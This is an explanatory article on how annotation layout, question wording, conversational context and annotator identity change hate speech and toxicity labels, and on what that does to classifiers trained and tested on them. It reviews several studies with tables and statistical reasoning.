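The table lists the main patterns and what could produce each. An asterisk marks a pattern with more than one possible cause. Any of these patterns could arise by chance in a small test, and a faulty data split could also produce a diagonal advantage.

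| Pattern in the grid | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| No differences anywhere* | The protocols give the same labels; or the labels differ on too few texts to show |
| Columns differ, but rows do not and there is no diagonal advantage* | One protocol's test labels have more random errors; its annotators really disagree more; p differs but stays on the same side of 1/2; or, in balanced accuracy and ROC-AUC, the positive rates differ |
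| One row is better in every column, in ROC-AUC as well as balanced accuracy* | The other protocol's training labels have more errors and the training set is small; or the other protocol supplies too few positives |
| One row is better in every column in balanced accuracy, but not in ROC-AUC | That protocol is more lenient, and a cut-off of 1/2 is too high for the test labels |
| Diagonal advantage in accuracy that disappears when the cut-off is reset* | A strictness shift; or errors that run mostly in one direction |
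| Loss in ROC-AUC in one direction only* | The stricter protocol does not distinguish between mild cases; or its training labels are noisier or contain few positives |
| Diagonal advantage in ROC-AUC, with a loss in both directions | A difference in meaning |
| Very small diagonal advantage, with one protocol lower in both its row and its column* | Noise and a small training set; or a slight difference in strictness or meaning |
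| An unmatched classifier beats the matched one in plain accuracy | The matched protocol's labels are poorer training material, and the training set is too small to make up for it |

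## What happened when only the layout of the annotation task changed?

Kern and colleagues varied only the arrangement of the questions on the screen. The share of positive labels differed by up to seven percentage points between the five layouts. The classifiers' scores also differed, and their ROC-AUC depended more on the test labels than on the training labels. Training and testing on the same layout did not visibly improve the scores.

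### An earlier experiment with a shortcut

The same team had already tested the idea on a small scale. *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022) examined how the structure of a hate speech task affects the labels. A conference presentation of the experiment, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022), gives the design. On the crowdsourcing platform Prolific, 1,007 annotators each labelled the same 20 tweets. Some chose between hate speech, offensive language and neither on one screen. Others first decided whether the tweet contained hate speech, and saw the question about offensive language only if they said no. A third group decided about offensive language first, and saw the question about hate speech only if they said yes.

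Kern and colleagues give the resulting percentages. The last column here is simply what remains.

| Arrangement | Hate speech | Offensive language | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate speech first | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Offensive language first | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

Annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of cases when that question came first and in 39.3% when it came second. The order of the questions may explain the difference, but each two-step arrangement also contained a shortcut. Annotators could skip the second question by answering yes when hate speech came first, or no when offensive language came first. Survey researchers call giving false answers to shorten a questionnaire motivated misreporting. Both shortcuts would push the hate speech figures in the direction observed, and the large remainder in the bottom row would be expected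 if some annotators said no just to move on.

The later experiment removed the shortcut by having every annotator answer both questions, regardless of their answer to the first. The gap between asking about hate speech first and asking about it second fell from 7.3 points to less than two. Much of the original gap may have come from the shortcut, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments used different tweets.

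### Five layouts for the same two questions

The 3,000 tweets came from a public collection of about 25,000 that Davidson and other researchers published in 2017. Three people had labeled each tweet in the sample as hate speech, offensive language or neither, and could pick only one label. Kern and colleagues considered this too restrictive and collected new labels, using the old ones only to select the sample. They drew tweets from nine groups, defined by how the three earlier votes had split. As a result, the sample included 1,925 tweets (64%) on which the earlier annotators had disagreed. Layout probably matters most for such contested tweets, so its effect on ordinary comments may be smaller.

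The 917 new annotators were also Prolific members, all in the United States, and did the work in November and December 2022 for a fixed hourly wage. Ma, Beck and colleagues (2024) report in *Effects of Training Data Collection Methods* that they divided the tweets at random into batches of 50, and each annotator labelled one batch under one layout. The five groups of annotators had similar demographics.

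The table describes each layout and gives the share of positive labels under it. The letters are the researchers' own and are unrelated to the invented protocols A and B in the earlier examples.

| Layout | What annotators did | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Saw one screen per tweet and ticked hate speech, offensive language, both or neither | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| B | Saw two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
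| C | Saw two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| D | Judged all their tweets for hate speech, then the same tweets for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| E | Judged all their tweets for offensive language, then the same tweets for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Layout A had at most 50 screens and the others had up to 100, so the layouts differed in length as well as arrangement. Kern and colleagues suspect that most real projects use something like A because it takes the fewest clicks.

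Layout A produced the lowest rates of both offensive language and hate speech. Reiter and colleagues re-analyzed these labels and found that putting both questions on one screen lowered the rate of offensive language by about six points. Across all five layouts, they found a standard deviation of 3.3 points for offensive language and 2.7 points for hate speech, while random sampling of 3,000 tweets would give a standard error of less than one point. A researcher who used a single layout to estimate how common hate speech is would therefore report a margin of error that is far too narrow.

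Some gaps in the table are more reliable than others. Kern and colleagues report that B's hate speech rate was significantly higher than C's, with a t-statistic (the gap divided by its standard error) of 5.93. That seems too high for a gap of 1.4 points. If the labels were independent, the standard error would be about 0.7 points and the t-statistic about 2. Labels from the same person are not independent, which usually makes the standard error larger. In the 2022 experiment, Eckman and colleagues found that differences between annotators explained 3% of the variation in labels. If the same held here, the standard error would be about 1.1 points. The 6.7-point gap between A and D would still be about six standard errors wide, but the gap between B and C could easily be due to chance.

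### Scores on the combined test set

The simplest comparison tests each classifier on the pooled labels from all five layouts. These are the averages for the BERT classifiers over ten seeds:

| Trained on | Hate speech: balanced accuracy | Hate speech: ROC-AUC | Offensive language: balanced accuracy | Offensive language: ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.690 | 0.806 | 0.772 | 0.846 |
| B | 0.704 | 0.803 | 0.792 | 0.866 |
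| C | 0.681 | 0.800 | 0.802 | 0.862 |
| D | 0.701 | 0.801 | 0.797 | 0.857 |
| E | 0.696 | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.863 |

For hate speech, the three layouts with the highest positive rates (D, E and B) also had the three highest balanced accuracies. ROC-AUC hardly differed between layouts and was highest for A, which had the lowest positive rate. Kern and colleagues do not comment on this pattern, but the cut-off of 1/2 could explain it, because it is too high for these labels and so favours classifiers that flag more tweets. This doesn't fully explain the pattern, since C had a slightly higher positive rate than A but a lower balanced accuracy.

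Kern and colleagues write in their discussion that classifiers trained on A performed best for hate speech. On the combined test set, this is true for ROC-AUC, but A ranked fourth of five in balanced accuracy.

For offensive language, classifiers trained on A scored lowest on both measures. A badly placed cut-off cannot explain a lower ROC-AUC, and because more than half the labels were positive, a cut-off of 1/2 was already close to the best one. So either A's labels were worse training data, or its annotators were labeling something slightly different.

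The team also trained LSTMs, older and much smaller neural networks that read a text word by word. In the published table of their scores, the two columns headed balanced accuracy mistakenly repeat BERT's ROC-AUC values. The other two columns are headed ROC-AUC, but the error makes that heading doubtful too. The hate speech scores in those columns range from 0.625 for C to 0.655 for D, and the layouts rank in nearly the same order as in BERT's balanced accuracy. For offensive language, D scored lowest and A second lowest, so A's last place may be partly specific to BERT.

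### Columns, rows and the diagonal

Kern and colleagues present the full grids as coloured charts and describe the main patterns in the text. The columns differed clearly, especially in ROC-AUC. A's offensive language labels were harder to predict than average, but its hate speech labels were the easiest to predict. D's offensive language labels were harder to predict than E's.

Fewer rows stood out. Classifiers trained on A did worst at finding offensive language, and the researchers report this for all test sets, presumably including A's own labels. Classifiers trained on C had lower balanced accuracy for hate speech across the test sets. The row differences were smaller in ROC-AUC, as expected if some of them came from the cut-off.

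The researchers offer two explanations for A's unusual labels. Annotators may have ticked one box and moved on, although the instructions allowed two. They may also have thought harder about the difference between hate speech and offensive language because they saw both options together. The tutorial could have encouraged either behavior. It defined offensive language as something that "does not meet the requirements of hate speech", which rules out ticking both boxes, but then showed an example of a tweet containing both.

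If many annotators under A ticked only one box, that could explain both of its column effects. A tweet with a vicious slur would count as hate speech but not as offensive language, while a tweet with milder swearing would count as offensive. A classifier for offensive language would then have to treat the worst language as a negative, which is hard to learn and to predict. The hate speech label, meanwhile, might go only to the clearest cases, which are easier to recognise. Counting how often annotators under each layout gave a tweet both labels could test this explanation.

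Classifiers scored no higher when trained and tested on the same layout (the diagonal of the grid) than when the layouts differed. Balanced accuracy can hide an advantage on the diagonal, but the ROC-AUC grids showed largely the same pattern. Matching the layout therefore had no large benefit in this experiment.

A small benefit is harder to rule out. The hate speech classifiers trained on different layouts agreed at an alpha of about 0.8, so if each flagged about 30% of the test tweets, any two would have disagreed on about 8%. Suppose that on those tweets the chance of a hate speech label differed by 15 points between layouts, always in favour of the matched classifier. The formula for accuracy lost would then give a diagonal advantage of 0.08 × 0.15, or about 1.2 points of plain accuracy. With only 750 test tweets, chance can produce a gap of half a point or more between two such classifiers.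 An advantage of one point would be hard to see in a coloured chart, and Kern and colleagues give neither a figure for the diagonal advantage nor a margin of error.

### Why the classifiers agreed more than the labels did

The table gives the lowest and highest Krippendorff's alpha that Kern and colleagues found among the ten pairs of layouts.

| | Majority labels | Classifiers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
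| Hate speech | 0.48 to 0.60 | 0.75 to 0.84 |
| Offensive language | 0.63 to 0.74 | 0.68 to 0.90 |

For hate speech, even the least similar pair of classifiers agreed better than the most similar pair of label sets.

Training smooths out label differences in several ways. If two of a test tweet's three annotators misread it, the majority label is wrong, but the mistake cannot affect the classifier's prediction because the tweet was not in its training data. The prediction depends on thousands of labels on other tweets, where one-off mistakes largely cancel out. The cut-off also hides any difference that leaves the chance of a positive label on the same side of 1/2. Finally, the classifiers started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same tweets, so they probably made many of the same mistakes.

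The low agreement between the label sets does not prove a large layout effect either. If one tweet in six were truly hateful and each annotator gave the wrong answer at random 20% of the time, about 30% of individual labels would be positive, as in the experiment. Two groups of three annotators labelling the same tweets under the same layout would then produce majority labels that agree at an alpha of only 0.48. The experiment's figures for hate speech start at that level, so random error could account for most of the disagreement. The experiment has no baseline from two groups working under an identical layout. The classifiers lack one too, although the ten seeds for each layout could supply part of it.

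Without a baseline, the most informative evidence is which differences between the labels also appeared in the classifiers. Layout E's hate speech labels agreed least with those from other layouts, at 0.48 to 0.51, but the classifiers trained on them were not outliers and agreed with the others at 0.76 to 0.80. The difference mostly disappeared in training, as random error would.

A's offensive language labels agreed less with the other four layouts' labels (0.63 to 0.66) than those agreed with one another (0.70 to 0.74). The gap was wider after training. Classifiers trained on A's labels agreed with the others at 0.68 to 0.75, while the others agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90. Random errors should not produce such a consistent difference, so A's annotators were probably applying the label "offensive" in a systematically different way.

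The learning curves also suggest that E's hate speech labels were noisy. Kern and colleagues trained classifiers on growing amounts of data, adding 1% at a time, and tested them on the combined test set. For offensive language, the layout made little difference. For hate speech, classifiers trained on E needed more data than the others to reach an acceptable score, but with the full training set their balanced accuracy was in the middle of the range. Label noise has this effect when data are scarce. However, the team trained only one classifier for each size and layout, so some of the differences may be due to the random seed.

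### Fatigue and the order of tweets

Under D and E, annotators went through their whole batch twice. Kern and colleagues suggest that they were tired or bored by the second round and labelled less carefully. Here are the positive rates again, arranged by whether the question came first or second:

| Question and arrangement | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, both questions for each tweet in turn | 29.6% (B) | 28.2% (C) |
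| Hate speech, separate rounds | 33.5% (D) | 31.8% (E) |
| Offensive language, both questions for each tweet in turn | 58.5% (C) | 58.8% (B) |
| Offensive language, separate rounds | 59.0% (E) | 54.4% (D) |

The only large drop is for offensive language in separate rounds. D's offensive language labels, which came from the second round, were also harder to predict than E's, which came from the first. This fits the fatigue explanation. But if fatigue is the cause, E's hate speech labels should be harder to predict than D's, and the researchers saw no such difference in the grid. E's slow learning curve is some evidence of poorer labels, so fatigue may have affected both second rounds without showing up in every measure.

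The researchers also refer to the "relatively poor performance" of D and E, but their averages hardly support this for D and E as training data. On the combined test set, classifiers trained on D and E ranked second and third in balanced accuracy for both hate speech and offensive language.

In 2023 the team had not yet tested for fatigue. In 2024, Ma and colleagues reported that under all five layouts, annotators were less likely to label a tweet as hate speech or offensive language the later it came in its batch. In *Improving Annotation Quality*, a dissertation that draws the team's studies together, Beck (2025) describes the effect as statistically significant but small.

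A falling rate could mean that annotators were tired, had become used to offensive language, or had learned to apply the definitions more strictly. Comparison with earlier tweets can also change a judgement. In the 2022 experiment, Eckman and colleagues found that annotators labelled the same middle group of tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after less hateful tweets and 33% of the time after more hateful ones. That 18-point gap is much larger than any difference between the five layouts, although it comes from a handful of tweets shown in a deliberately arranged order.

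A classifier cannot learn these order effects, whatever their cause, because its input is only the tweet's text, not the tweet's position in the batch. When the order is random, label shifts caused by position act like noise and give the matched classifier no advantage.

### Noise or concept drift?

A grid cannot show whether layout effects are noise or concept drift, because that depends on whether one layout's labels are more correct than another's. Kern and colleagues use "noise" to include systematic errors too. If the true answer for a hateful tweet is "both", annotators who tick only one box are making a predictable error that a classifier can learn.

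If layout effects are noise, a developer should look for the layout with the fewest errors. A's hate speech labels were the easiest to predict, but this doesn't show that they had the fewest errors, since labels can be easy to predict because annotators applied them only to obvious cases. If layout effects are concept drift, no layout is best in general, and the developer has to decide what the classifier is meant to detect.

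E's hate speech labels look noisy, and A's offensive language labels look systematically different. Even so, the classifiers trained on A's labels had no visible advantage when tested on A's labels. If they really did worst even there, then A's labels were poor training material, however else they differed.

A different design could better separate momentary error from genuine differences in judgement. Chew and colleagues recommend collecting repeated judgements and using a crossed design, in which the same annotators label the same items. In the five-layout experiment, each annotator answered each question about a tweet only once. If people labelled some tweets twice under one layout, the changes between their answers would show how much of the variation is momentary error. Chew and colleagues caution that patterns in such data are evidence of genuine differences in judgement, not proof,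 and they have tried their method on only one task, judging logical inference between sentences.

Kern and colleagues recommend collecting labels with several layouts, partly so that the test set doesn't reflect the quirks of a single layout. This works well if the layout effects are noise, because mixing dilutes errors specific to one layout. If the effects are concept drift, the mixed labels average answers to slightly different questions, and a developer who cares about only one of those questions would do better to keep the layouts separate.

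### Limits and later work

All the annotators lived in the United States and came from one platform, and all the tweets were in English. Perceptions of hate speech vary between countries, and so do the survey effects that inspired the experiment. The team also regretted leaving out a version of A with the options in reverse order. Hate speech was always the first option on that screen, so the team could not separate the effect of the single screen from the effect of the option order.

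No published study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have repeated the full grid. Reiter and colleagues re-analysed the human labels but left training classifiers to future work. *Bringing Survey Methodology to Machine Learning*, a talk about the experiment by Eckman, Kern and colleagues, listed a replication with images as a next step. The closest later result is from *Task Configuration Impacts Annotation Quality and Model Training Performance* (Bauchwitz and Cummings, 2025), which studied crowdworkers who outline objects in images. The workers produced better outlines when paid per object rather than per image, and when they used a paintbrush tool rather than one for dragging polygons or curves. Many errors caused by the task set-up made the trained models worse, but the models were robust to error patterns that are common across crowdsourcing methods. Hate speech labels often can't be plainly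 wrong in the way an outline can, so the study offers little evidence about differences in meaning.

Research on toxicity labels still tends to omit the layout of the annotation task. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of why annotators disagree about offensive and hateful language, lists the annotation set-up and the order of items among the factors it does not account for.

The public dataset *Tweet Annotation Sensitivity Experiment 2* contains every label with its layout and an anonymous annotator ID. Anyone could use it to compare how often two people agree under the same layout and under different ones, which would supply the missing baseline for the labels. They could also use the team's published code to retrain the classifiers and calculate the diagonal advantage with a margin of error.

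## What happens when annotators are asked a different question or shown more context?

Annotators answered the same two questions in all five layouts. Asking a different question, or showing annotators the comment that a text replies to, can change what they are judging, so there is more reason to expect the labels to differ in meaning and classifiers to show a diagonal advantage. In experiments that varied the question or context, the labels did change, sometimes for most of the texts that anyone had called toxic. There is less evidence about classifiers, because none of the published experiments appears to have a complete train-test grid.

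### Noting features or judging a violation

Balagopalan and colleagues compared two ways of finding out whether an item breaks a rule. In the factual condition, annotators ticked which of three features were present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if an annotator ticked any of them. In the direct condition, annotators read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer. The four settings were a dress code, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings, and forum comments, each with 2,000 items and 20 labels per item in each condition.

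The forum rule banned negative remarks about characteristics such as race or religion, threats, and obscene language. The comments came from Civil Comments, a public archive of comments on news sites. The researchers chose comments that arguably contained a banned feature, so the results do not show how often the two conditions would differ on ordinary comments.

Factual labels produced more violations in all four settings. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for comments, compared with 15 to 20 for meals and dogs. Separate tests of each item found a significant difference for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. A test at the 5% level can flag up to 5% of items when nothing has changed, so the figure for comments is not evidence of a difference by itself. But it doesn't show that the other 96.5% were unaffected either, because with 20 labels per condition, a comment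 that splits the annotators reaches significance only if the two conditions differ by about 30 points. The average over all 2,000 comments is better evidence, and its shift towards more violations was highly significant.

The factual annotators might have answered differently only because they did not know what their answers were for. To check this, the researchers told a third group that the purpose was to evaluate whether a comment was "respectful". This group's answers differed significantly from the direct judgements on about 10% of comments, a larger gap than before.

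The team then trained a small language model, ALBERT, on each kind of label and tested it on direct judgements of held-out comments. Training on direct judgements instead of factual labels raised accuracy by 5.54%. Keeping the factual labels but switching to the larger BERT raised it by only 2.12%. Classifiers trained on factual labels also wrongly flagged more comments.

Both figures are uncertain. Scores in the comment setting varied a lot, and for some models the difference between the two kinds of training label was significant in an unpaired test but possibly not in a paired one. The researchers also report a result that was not significant after correction for multiple testing, but their wording doesn't make clear whether they mean the 5.54% figure or only the 6.42% gain on the most contentious comments. Whether BERT or ALBERT scored higher depended on the random starting values, so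 2.12% is an unreliable basis for comparison. ALBERT had already been trained on Civil Comments, so it may have seen some of the test comments. Any such exposure was the same for both kinds of label, but it may have narrowed the gap between them.

### Why the factual labels did worse

Without a test on factual labels, the results cannot show whether those labels are worse for training in general or just reflect a different standard.

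A difference in how strictly annotators judge could explain much of the loss. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a wrong verdict could harm someone, while wrongly ticking a descriptive label only misdescribes a comment. Annotators judging violations would therefore apply a higher threshold to the same evidence.

The classifiers' predictions fit this explanation. The share of comments flagged was 13.48 points higher after factual training for comments that mentioned men, and 14.55 points higher for those that mentioned women. Suppose the two classifiers agreed on everything except an extra 14% of comments that only the factual one flagged. If 30% of those flags were right, the loss would be 0.14 × (0.70 − 0.30), or 5.6 points, about the size of the reported gap. Raising the cut-off might then recover most of it. The main results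 cannot settle this, because they consist of accuracy, false-positive rates and F1, which all depend on the cut-off. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of positives found.)

The researchers counted a comment as a violation if an annotator ticked at least one feature, which also raises the positive rate by itself. If an annotator wrongly ticks each feature 5% of the time, independently, 14% of harmless comments count as violations, whereas someone who gives a single verdict has only one chance to make that mistake. This can't be the whole explanation, since annotators in the factual condition also ticked 11 of the 12 individual features more often.

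That reply is also weak, because people in the direct condition ticked features after giving their verdict, and someone who has just answered "no violation" has little reason to tick "obscene language". But when the researchers used part of the data to compare verdicts given before and after the questions about features, they found no significant difference. Knowing the rule therefore seems to matter more than the order of the questions.

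Splitting a judgement into parts also changes the answers of language models. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, gave models the same texts and the same definition of hate speech, and had them either answer directly or answer questions about parts of the definition. A fixed rule then combined the answers about the parts. Splitting significantly improved agreement with human labels in 20% of comparisons and reduced it in about 37%. On HateXplain, it lowered the macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol from 0.776 to 0.720. The rule there required the model to answer both that the post targets a group and that it is abusive, whereas one tick out of three was enough in the forum experiment. Splitting a judgement can evidently reduce agreement with human labels even when the rule doesn't make violations easier to find.

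### Asking for an opinion or supplying criteria

Röttger and colleagues varied how much room annotators had for personal judgement. They randomly assigned 60 people in the UK to three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 tweets. The opinion group was told to say whether they personally found each tweet hateful, regardless of what others might think. The guidelines group used a detailed document to decide whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech. The short-definition group answered the same question using only a one-sentence definition.

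| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 | 85% |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 | 84% |
| Guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 | 97% |

Fleiss' kappa corrects agreement for chance, much as alpha does. The last column follows from the study's agreement rates but does not appear in the study. If two annotators agree with average probability *a*, no classifier can match more than (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2 of their individual labels.

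Asking about "criteria" instead of personal feelings made no visible difference until annotators also had the detailed guidelines. The two agreement measures together imply that the less common answer made up about 20% of the labels in the opinion and short-definition groups and 17% in the guidelines group. If that answer was "hateful" in every group, the guidelines hardly changed the share of "hateful" labels and mainly made annotators agree more on which tweets were hateful.

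Röttger and colleagues did not train classifiers, but the ceilings show that a grid could have a column effect of 12 points. Classifiers could score that much higher on the guidelines group's individual labels than on the opinion group's, whatever labels they were trained on. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary tweets, because the researchers chose only tweets on which three earlier annotators had split two to one.

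In Balagopalan and colleagues' terms, all three groups made factual judgements. Deciding whether a tweet counts as hate speech is different from deciding whether it breaks a platform's rules, even if the rules ban hate speech. A platform that trains on labels from carefully guided annotators could therefore still get a classifier that flags more than its moderators would.

### Changing the definition for a language model

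Two studies from 2026 used language models in place of annotators and varied the definition while keeping the texts the same. Paschalides and colleagues ran models with and without each dataset's definition. Adding the definition, along with descriptions of the labels, changed up to 28% of a model's predictions. It significantly improved agreement with the dataset's human labels in 29% of comparisons and reduced it in another 29%.

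A written definition can therefore change the models' labels a great deal without bringing them closer to the labels of the annotators who supposedly used it. The annotators may not have followed the definition closely, or the models may have misapplied it. For HateXplain, the researchers could not verify the wording of the original definition and used one from an earlier dataset with the same three classes.

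The other study, *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), found almost no effect. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to apply six definitions to 392 conversations from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. On hate speech, the labels from any two definitions, or from a definition and the human annotators, differed on only one to eight of the 392 conversations (3 to 20 per 1,000). The researchers attribute this to hate speech having tight boundaries that most definitions capture in a sentence. But HarmBench has no hate speech category, so the sample may contain few borderline cases, and even very different definitions would agree on conversations that are clearly not hate speech.

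Both studies measured how a definition changes a model's own answers, which is different from measuring how a classifier trained on those answers would score against labels made under another definition.

### Showing annotators the earlier comment

Pavlopoulos and colleagues gave the same 250 Wikipedia comments to two separate groups of annotators. One group saw each comment alone, while the other also saw the comment it replied to and the discussion title. The two groups labeled 13 comments (5.2%) differently. Nine were labeled toxic only with context, and four only without it.

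The share is small because most comments were harmless either way. The annotators called 11 comments toxic without context and 16 with it, but only seven were toxic under both protocols. Of the 20 comments that either group called toxic, 13 changed label.

*Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* repeated the comparison on 10,000 comments from Civil Comments. Again about 5% of the labels changed. Context had made the Wikipedia comments look more toxic, but here the share of annotators who found a comment toxic fell with context for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6%. The researchers still describe the result as consistent with their earlier work. The annotators differed as well as the context, since the original labels came from ten annotators per comment and the new ones from five newly recruited people.

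*Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021) found a larger effect on 8,018 tweets. Crowdworkers labelled each tweet after reading the tweets before it, and about three months later workers from the same pool labelled the tweets without that context. Workers called 18% of the tweets abusive without context and 10% with it. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021) counted 1,070 tweets whose label had changed.

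| Texts | Labels that changed | Changed, among texts toxic under either protocol | Toxicity with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 Wikipedia comments | 5.2% | 65% | Higher |
| 10,000 news comments | 5.3% | Not reported | Mostly lower |
| 8,018 tweets | 13.3% | 64% | Lower |

Swearing helps explain the drop on Twitter. In Menini and colleagues' data, the correlation between profanity in a tweet and an abusive label was 0.77 without context but 0.39 with it. Annotators who could read the conversation often saw that friends were joking. On Wikipedia's discussion pages, the earlier comment may more often reveal that a polite-looking reply is sarcastic. The 250 comments alone don't establish the increase there, because a split at least as uneven as nine to four would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. But in the study's larger dataset, annotators called 0.6% of comments toxic without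 context and 1.5% of a separate random sample toxic with it.

Menini and colleagues also report that tweets with more context available were less likely to be labelled abusive. Much of this trend was present even when annotators didn't see the context. Among tweets with one earlier tweet available, annotators labelled 20% abusive without seeing context and 12% when they saw it. Among tweets with six or more, they labelled 14% abusive without context and 6% with it. Tweets deep in a conversation were evidently milder to begin with, although showing context reduced their abusive share by a larger proportion.

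Noise, rather than context, clearly accounts for a good part of the changed labels. Anuchitanukul and colleagues reread all 1,070 changed tweets and judged that context had been needed for 55% of them. They attributed 31% to annotators' mistakes in one round or the other, and considered the remaining 14% so unclear that either label was arbitrary. By this count, context mattered for about 7% of the 8,018 tweets. The percentages are rough because a single researcher did the rereading.

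Context can also reduce noise in the labels. Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak (2022) had the same annotators label more than 10,000 YouTube comments in and out of context for *Quantifying the impact of context*, and report that context improved label quality, as measured by agreement. If this is generally true, labels given in context should be easier to predict, at least for a classifier that can read the context too.

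The largest effect comes from a task with different categories. In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022) asked annotators to label Reddit comments as hate speech, counter speech or neutral. Judgements of most comments changed when annotators saw the preceding comment. This is understandable, because it is hard to tell whether a comment counters hate speech without knowing what it replies to.

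### Training on labels given in context

To test classifiers, Pavlopoulos and colleagues used their larger dataset and scored every classifier against labels given in context. These are the average ROC-AUC scores over five random splits of the data:

| Classifier | Trained on labels without context (unmatched) | Trained on labels with context (matched) |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, a small neural network | 0.565 | 0.564 |
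| BiLSTM that also reads the earlier comment | 0.561 | 0.580 |
| BERT | 0.759 | 0.735 |
| BERT, with a BiLSTM reading the earlier comment | 0.746 | 0.745 |
| BERT reading both comments | 0.733 | 0.735 |

The matched classifiers scored 0.001 lower on average. The researchers found no evidence of a consistent or large gain from training on labels given in context.

The experiment could easily have missed a two- or three-point advantage from training and testing on labels from the same protocol. Only 151 of the 10,000 comments labelled in context were toxic, and each test set, a fifth of the data, held about 30 of them. With 30 toxic and 1,970 harmless comments and a true ROC-AUC of 0.75, the standard error of a single score is about 0.05, or five points. Averaging over five splits reduces this error less than it would with fresh data, because all the splits draw on the same 151 toxic comments.

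Pavlopoulos and colleagues suggest instead that context-sensitive comments are too rare to affect the scores. They are rare among all comments, but ROC-AUC gives the toxic comments as a group the same weight as the harmless ones, and most of the toxic comments in the test were probably context-sensitive. Context raised the number of comments labelled toxic from 59 to 151 per 10,000. If the two samples are comparable, at least 92 of the 151, or about 60%, would not have been labelled toxic without context.

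A better explanation may be that the classifiers could not learn what the context revealed to annotators. For a classifier that reads only the comment, a label that depends on the earlier comment is partly noise, as is the effect of a tweet's position in a batch. The classifiers that read both comments had the information they needed, but only about 90 toxic training examples to learn how to use it. The classifiers trained on labels made without context had only about 35 toxic examples and did as well, so matching the training labels to the test labels did not help, even though it provided more toxic examples.

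Larger differences appear when researchers change the text given to the classifier. Yu and colleagues report that neural networks did significantly better on their Reddit labels when they were also given the preceding comment. On the news comments, Perspective's error was smaller when it was given the preceding comment, but only when the test was limited to comments whose labels depended enough on context. Perspective had been trained on labels given without context in both conditions, so its training protocol cannot explain the improvement.

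### Harder labels or a failure to transfer?

Menini and colleagues trained classifiers on labels given with and without context, but tested each classifier only on the kind of label it was trained on. BERT reached a macro F1 of 0.893 on the labels given without context. On the labels given in context, where its input also included the earlier tweets, it reached only 0.756 to 0.766, depending on how many were included.

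Both results come from classifiers trained and tested on labels from the same protocol, so the drop cannot be a failure to transfer from one protocol to the other. One possible cause was the smaller number of abusive tweets in the labels given in context. The researchers tested this by cutting both datasets to 800 abusive and 6,456 non-abusive tweets. The gap remained, and classifiers scored 0.903 on labels given without context and 0.766 to 0.783 on labels given with it. The most likely reason is that labels given in context are harder to predict. A classifier can do well on labels given without context by looking for swear words, but for labels given in context it has to work out whether two people are joking, which is difficult to learn from a few hundred abusive examples.

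The published counts allow a rough estimate of the missing cells. Annotators labeled 1,472 tweets abusive without context and 800 with context, and 1,070 labels changed, so about 601 tweets were abusive under both protocols. A classifier that perfectly reproduced the labels given without context would therefore have a macro F1 of 0.73 on the labels given in context. The score is the same in the other direction, because F1 doesn't change when predictions and labels are swapped.

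If real unmatched classifiers also scored 0.73, the diagonal advantage would be about 0.10, since the matched cells average about 0.83. They might score lower, because no classifier reproduces its training labels perfectly, or higher, because training averages out some of the random errors that make the two sets of labels differ. Part of any advantage would come from a change in strictness, since showing annotators context nearly halved the positive rate. Menini and colleagues have published both sets of labels, so other researchers could fill in the missing cells. They would have to give every classifier the same input to isolate the effect of the labels, and use ROC-AUC as well as F1 to separate differences in strictness from differences in what the labels mean.

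## What happens when different people do the labelling?

Researchers can also keep the texts and the question the same and change who answers. Binns and colleagues trained classifiers on men's or women's labels and tested each classifier on both. They found no advantage when the training and test labels came from the same gender. Later studies chose annotators by ethnicity, sexual orientation or membership of the group a post targets, but tested their classifiers on outside datasets or on only one group's labels. The effect of matching training and test annotators is therefore still unknown for those groups.

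### Men's and women's labels

Binns and colleagues trained classifiers on men's, women's or mixed ratings of Wikipedia comments and tested each on all three sets of ratings. The table shows the share of toxic comments each classifier found and, in brackets, the share of harmless comments it wrongly flagged.

| | Tested on women's labels | Tested on men's labels | Tested on mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
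| **Trained on women's labels** | 42.7% (2.7%) | 46.7% (2.6%) | 45.3% (2.1%) |
| **Trained on men's labels** | 42.0% (2.5%) | 46.4% (2.2%) | 44.8% (1.9%) |
| **Trained on mixed labels** | 45.2% (3.2%) | 49.8% (3.0%) | 54.6% (4.7%) |

For men and women alone, the matched cells are 0.43 and 0.46 after rounding, and the unmatched cells are 0.47 and 0.42. Both pairs average 0.445, so the diagonal advantage is zero (0.002 without rounding). Both kinds of classifier found about four percentage points more of the toxic comments when tested against men's labels, so the column effect is 0.04. Balanced accuracy gives a similar result, with a diagonal advantage below 0.002 and a column effect of 0.02.

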